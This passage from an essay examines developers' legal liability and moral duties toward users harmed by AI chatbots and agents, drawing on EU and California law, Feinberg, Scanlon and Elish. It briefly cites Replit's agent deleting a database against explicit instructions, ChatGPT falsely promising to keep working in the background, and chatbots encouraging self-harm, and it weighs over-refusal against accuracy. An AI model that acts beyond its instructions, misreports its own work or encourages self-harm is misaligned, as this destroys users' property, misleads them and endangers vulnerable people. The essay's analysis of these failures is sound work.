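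The largest uncertainty is whether a wrong answer counts as a defect in the software. The directive's introductory text excludes information from the definition of a product. An Austrian newspaper once advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice injured her foot, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

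That decision concerned printed advice under the old directive, and a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, generates a personal answer for each user. A court could decide that a chatbot exists to produce reliable answers and is defective if it produces dangerous ones. It could also decide that the answer is information and the software worked normally. If courts take the second view, the new directive will do little for patients who follow bad advice, though it could still help users whose agents destroy their personal files.

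### California's two AI liability laws

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out a defense like Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It would also stop a developer from avoiding liability just because an agent deleted a database without being told to.

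AB 316 does not make developers automatically liable. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another person was partly at fault. Marta would still have to prove her case, and the jury could reduce her compensation.

SB 243, the companion-chatbot law that requires operators to report crisis referrals, gives users a more specific right to sue. As enacted, it requires operators to maintain a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Operators must make clear that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

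A person who suffers an injury because an operator breaks these rules can claim their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The minimum payment could make some smaller cases worth bringing. The rules also give plaintiffs a written standard to cite, so they don't have to rely only on a general duty of care.

The law imposes no general duty to give accurate answers, so it would not help Marta with either her medicine or her savings. It took effect after Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer died. It was in force when Mathias Habib died, but a court would first have to decide whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot under the law and whether a user in Lebanon can invoke the law.

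## Whether developers owe a moral duty to users who harm themselves

A user can lose a lawsuit for reasons that have little to do with right and wrong, such as living in Maryland or having no proof of what caused an injury. So a developer may have a moral duty to its users even where the law gives them nothing. The main argument against such a duty starts from the user's choice:

1. The user freely chose to rely on the AI system.
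2. The user knew that it could be wrong.
3. The user bore the cost when it was.
4. People who freely and knowingly risk only their own interests have no complaint against whoever supplied the means.
5. So the developer wronged nobody and had no duty to prevent the harm.

This argument works well for small risks that everybody understands. If a man follows a chatbot's recipe and the soup is too salty, nobody owes him an apology. The argument is weaker for serious harm. Step 3 is usually close to true, but a user's death also hurts his or her family, who did not choose the risk. The other steps need more discussion.

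### Was the choice voluntary?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1973), in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, asked when the state may protect people from themselves. He thought it should not override a competent adult's voluntary choice for that adult's own good, but that it may prevent a self-harming choice that is substantially nonvoluntary, or step in briefly to find out whether a choice is voluntary.

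Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. A fully voluntary choice is made with knowledge of all the relevant facts and without pressure. Misinformation, strong emotion, alcohol and immaturity all make a choice less voluntary.

John Stuart Mill gives the example of an official who sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. The official may pull him back, because the man wants to cross the river and does not want to fall into it. Once the man knows the danger, he may go ahead.

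Marta is much like the man on the bridge. On the chatbot's advice, she chose to stop a heart medicine she thought she no longer needed, but she did not choose the week in hospital that resulted. The same is true of the man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, if he did not know it would poison him. Feinberg describes a patient who wants a drug because he wrongly believes it is harmless, and argues that refusing him the drug protects him from his ignorance, not from his free choice.

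Step 2 is also weaker than it looks. Marta knew that chatbots make mistakes, but to accept the risk knowingly, she would have needed some idea of how often answers like the one she got are wrong. The developer is much more likely to have that information, and experiments have found that users often misjudge how much AI is helping them.

People always choose with incomplete information, so this standard could make almost every choice nonvoluntary. Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg's later work requires only that a choice be "voluntary enough", with a threshold that rises with the size and irreversibility of the possible harm. A user needs to know almost nothing about a chatbot's accuracy to follow its film recommendation, but a lot to stop taking a heart medicine on its advice.

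Arneson himself thinks Feinberg gives voluntary choice too much weight. Interference can prevent enormous harm while restricting freedom only slightly, as a seat-belt law does. People also differ in how well they choose, through no fault of their own. If he is right, step 4 can fail even for a user who fully understood the risk.

But Feinberg was writing about state coercion, mainly through the criminal law, and Arneson finds no clear position in Feinberg's work on how private individuals should treat each other. A developer doesn't coerce anyone by making its chatbot ask about Marta's condition before answering. Feinberg's distinction shows when a user's choice does not excuse the developer, but not why the developer owed the user anything.

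### Can a developer wrong someone who chose to trust it?

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, explains how this applies to trust. It is wrong to lead people, deliberately or negligently, to form a reasonable but false expectation about what you will do, if the expectation matters to them. They have good reason to object because they build their plans on such expectations.

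This directly challenges step 4. Suppose a friend offers you a lift to the airport but forgets, and you miss your flight. You chose to trust the friend and you were the one harmed, but the friend still wronged you. Mark van Roojen points out in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* that we naturally think of this kind of duty as owed to the person whose expectations somebody raised. He also notes that the duty to do what you led someone to expect can apply without a promise.

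Some AI failures fit this account closely, such as ChatGPT's false promise to work in the background. Jason Lemkin also had reason to expect Replit's agent to leave his database alone.

Bad advice is harder to fit under Scanlon's principles, because they concern what the other party will do and Marta's false belief was about a medicine. But she might also have expected the company to take reasonable care that its health answers were accurate, which is a belief about what the company will do. That expectation would be reasonable if the company advertised its chatbot for health questions, and much less reasonable if the chatbot made clear that it could not judge her case.

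On Scanlon's account, a developer could also meet the duty with a timely warning. According to Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, a person who raised an expectation without promising anything may give a warning or compensate for the loss instead of doing what the other person expected. Thomsen notes that it is very easy to qualify an expectation, for instance by adding that you may change your mind. But a general notice that chatbots make mistakes will hardly lower Marta's expectations if it appears right below a confident, detailed answer.

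It would be odd if a developer owed its users less because its product was worse. That would follow if a developer could escape its duty by arguing that chatbots are so well known for mistakes that nobody can reasonably expect accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem for Scanlon's theory of promising. If a friend has broken so many promises that nobody believes him any more, the theory seems to imply that his next promise does not bind him, unless the obligation has some other source. A developer also weakens its argument if it sells its chatbot as a useful source of answers.

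### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Another argument for a duty comes from the economics of accidents. It holds, roughly, that responsibility for an accident should go to whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Jules Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* links this idea of the "cheapest cost avoider" to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi.

The developer is often the party best placed to prevent harm from user error. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, explains that a single design change by the company spares every user the effort of constant care. The same reasoning usually fails for malicious use, because people can easily avoid being malicious. A company also has trouble defeating someone who keeps adapting to get around a safeguard, whereas users who rely on the product want the safeguard to work.

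Let *K* be the one-time cost of a safeguard, *n* the number of uses, *h* the cost that the safeguard adds to each use, and *c* the cost to a user of taking care without it. If both prevent the same harm, the safeguard is cheaper when:

*K* + *n* × *h* < *n* × *c*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 million people ask a chatbot about stopping a medicine. If each spent ten minutes checking the answer with a pharmacist, they would spend about 1.7 million hours in total. A safeguard that takes 20,000 hours to build and adds 20 seconds of questions to each conversation would take about 76,000 hours. But if the chatbot refused to answer and sent everyone to a doctor for a two-hour visit, the total would be about 20 million hours. With so many users, the comparison depends almost entirely on whether the safeguard takes less of each user's time (*h*) than checking the answer would (*c*), and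 hardly at all on the time needed to build it.

The cheapest avoider can also be hard to identify. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that if either party could prevent an accident and neither can see the other's costs, both may take too little care. Segal (2026) argues in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* that with AI, the most visible person, such as a doctor or driver, often looks like the cheapest avoider but has little control over the risk. He would place legal responsibility on whoever can best observe and manage the risk across the whole system.

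Being able to prevent harm easily does not by itself create a moral duty to do so. Marta's neighbour might be a pharmacist who could have corrected the answer in a minute, but he did nothing wrong by staying at home. The developer is in a different position because it built the product, profits from it and receives her question before she acts.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Step 1 focuses on the user, who is often the last person to act before the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) warns that this person may have had little control. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

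One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, the automation handed control to the pilots, and they responded wrongly. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Two of the pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated planes, so they had less practice flying by hand.

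Elish accepts that these people made mistakes, and does not think the operator is always blamed. For example, the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while showing the technician that it had delivered no dose. The technician could not see the error, and the press blamed the computer.

Before blaming a user, we should check what they could see and control. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, so blaming him for the deletion would make him a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing had the time and means to look it up, so most of the blame placed on the lawyer is fair.

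Elish also suggests that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. If that is true of AI users, it would keep some cases out of court records too. But Elish's concept only shows that people can blame the wrong person. Whether the developer deserves the blame instead depends on what the developer could have done.

### The case for leaving users alone

Respect for adults is a good reason to resist a broad duty. Feinberg warned that adults treated as children will gradually lose the power to judge for themselves. He also thought that a large risk could be reasonable, depending partly on what the person hopes to gain and whether a safer option exists. A tenant who faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer may be wise to use a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. An outsider can't easily weigh that risk for her, because only she knows how much she values keeping the flat.

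Some people would go further than Feinberg and protect choices based on false beliefs. Arneson explains this view, without adopting it, by comparing people with countries. A country has the right to run its economy on a mistaken theory, and its neighbours have no right to send in troops to correct the mistake. By the same reasoning, Marta has the right to act on a mistaken belief about her medicine.

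Protection can also harm careful users. Suppose that a chatbot answers a medical question correctly with probability *q*. A correct answer is worth *B* to the user, and a wrong one does harm *H*. Refusing to answer is better on average only if:

*H* ÷ *B* > *q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

If a chatbot is right 99% of the time, refusing to answer is justified only when the harm from a wrong answer is more than 99 times the benefit of a right one. At 99.9%, the harm must be more than 999 times the benefit. So refusals become harder to justify as models improve, except where a mistake could kill someone. This calculation also overstates the case for refusal, because it assumes that a person who gets no answer comes to no harm, when some would guess or find a worse source.

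Hedging does less harm, but it affects every conversation. If a chatbot adds the same warning to a question about socks as to one about heart medicine, users will learn to skip the warning.

Privacy is the most serious objection to watching for users in danger. Feinberg opposed laws against private immorality partly because enforcing them would require the authorities to look into people's locked rooms. Some people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. If they learn that a worrying sentence could lead to a call to their parents or the police, they may stop writing such sentences, and the company would lose the chance to help them. Detection systems also make mistakes, and a visit from the police could badly frighten someone who was only writing a sad story.

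These objections are strongest against refusing requests, alerting other people and storing conversations, but weak against giving an accurate, specific warning. Respecting a user's choice is a reason to warn them, because nobody can freely accept a risk that the company has kept from them.

### Four separate duties

People who disagree about "a duty to users" may have different duties in mind. The phrase can mean at least four, and the arguments for some are stronger than for others.

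| Possible duty | Main support | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| To warn | Adults need the facts to choose freely (Feinberg), and correcting an expectation costs little (Scanlon) | Users ignore warnings that appear everywhere |
| To design against foreseeable overreliance | One change can save millions of users constant care, and users often have little control (Elish) | Careful users may lose time or useful answers |
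| To step in during a crisis | Brief interference is justified when a dangerous choice may not be voluntary (Feinberg) | Monitoring invades privacy and produces false alarms |
| To look for and record harm | The developer is often the only one who can see patterns across users (Segal) | Searches may expose private conversations |

Two hypothetical users show how much a developer's duty depends on the person. Nadia, a freelance programmer, knows that coding agents sometimes delete files. In a hurry one evening, she skips her usual backup, and the agent deletes a month of her own work. Leo is 15, and for several weeks he has been telling a chatbot late at night that he does not want to live.

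The developer has met its duty to warn Nadia if it told her plainly that the agent could delete files. Another warning would have changed nothing. A notice about accuracy is almost useless to Leo, because his age and distress make his choices less voluntary no matter how many facts he has.

The argument for better design applies to both of them. People predictably skip backups, and an agent that made one automatically would have saved Nadia's work with a few seconds of computing. The developer should probably have built that in. But Nadia knew there was no automatic backup, so she has much less reason than Marta to say that the company wronged her. Her complaint would be stronger if the agent had ignored an instruction not to delete anything. In Leo's case, the chatbot should not agree that his situation is hopeless or encourage him to confide only in it. Adults lose very little from these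 limits.

Nadia is not in a crisis, but the agent could still ask her to confirm a deletion it can't reverse, much as the official at the bridge gives a warning. If she confirms, the agent should go ahead. Leo has the clearest claim to intervention of anyone discussed here, because he is young and distressed, and death is irreversible. Even so, the developer should start with the least intrusive steps, such as urging him to talk to someone he trusts and giving him a crisis line. Alerting a parent may be right if the danger is serious, but it is a bigger step, because it discloses what he wrote and some teenagers are unsafe at home.

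A developer usually can't be sure which of them is typing. It can partly solve this with protective defaults that adults can change, so Nadia could switch off the pause before deletions. Feinberg similarly thought the state should constantly remind smokers of the dangers and might make smoking harder or less attractive, but should not ban it.

The developer should count both cases. A thousand losses like Nadia's would show that people keep skipping backups, even though hers may look trivial by itself. Leo's conversations are much more sensitive, so the developer should record that a crisis occurred and how the chatbot replied, and keep as little else about him as possible.

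### Harm that a developer chose not to measure

A developer might accept these duties but reply that it didn't know its users were coming to harm. Ignorance is a good excuse if nobody could have found out, but a poor one if the company could have found out at a reasonable cost and decided not to look. Similarly, a passage quoted in the California case *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* treats failing to take reasonable care to check whether information is accurate as something that can be negligent.

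If developers were obliged to act only on the harms they knew about, a company that searched for injuries would owe its users more than one that avoided searching. Users could reasonably reject this rule because it rewards companies that avoid searching for leaving them in danger.

Large developers also can't easily claim that a harm was too rare to find. If it appears in one conversation in 10,000 (an invented rate), a random sample of 30,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. Reviewers would still have to recognise the harm, and the conversation would have to show it. Many conversations don't, so the developer would also need follow-up surveys or an easy way for people to complain.

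Privacy can be a legitimate reason not to search users' conversations for signs of injury, but how strong a reason depends on what else the company does with them. A company that already analyses conversations to learn what keeps people coming back can hardly object to such a search on privacy grounds. Fear of lawsuits explains why a company might prefer not to know about injuries, but it doesn't reduce what the company owes to the people it could have protected.

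Some developers have a better excuse for missing these harms. A company that releases a model for people to run on their own computers may never see a conversation, and a small firm can't afford the research that a large one can. They could still test the model on foreseeable questions before release and give users somewhere to report problems. If they do that and miss a harm, they are much less to blame than a company that had the conversations and never checked them for harm.
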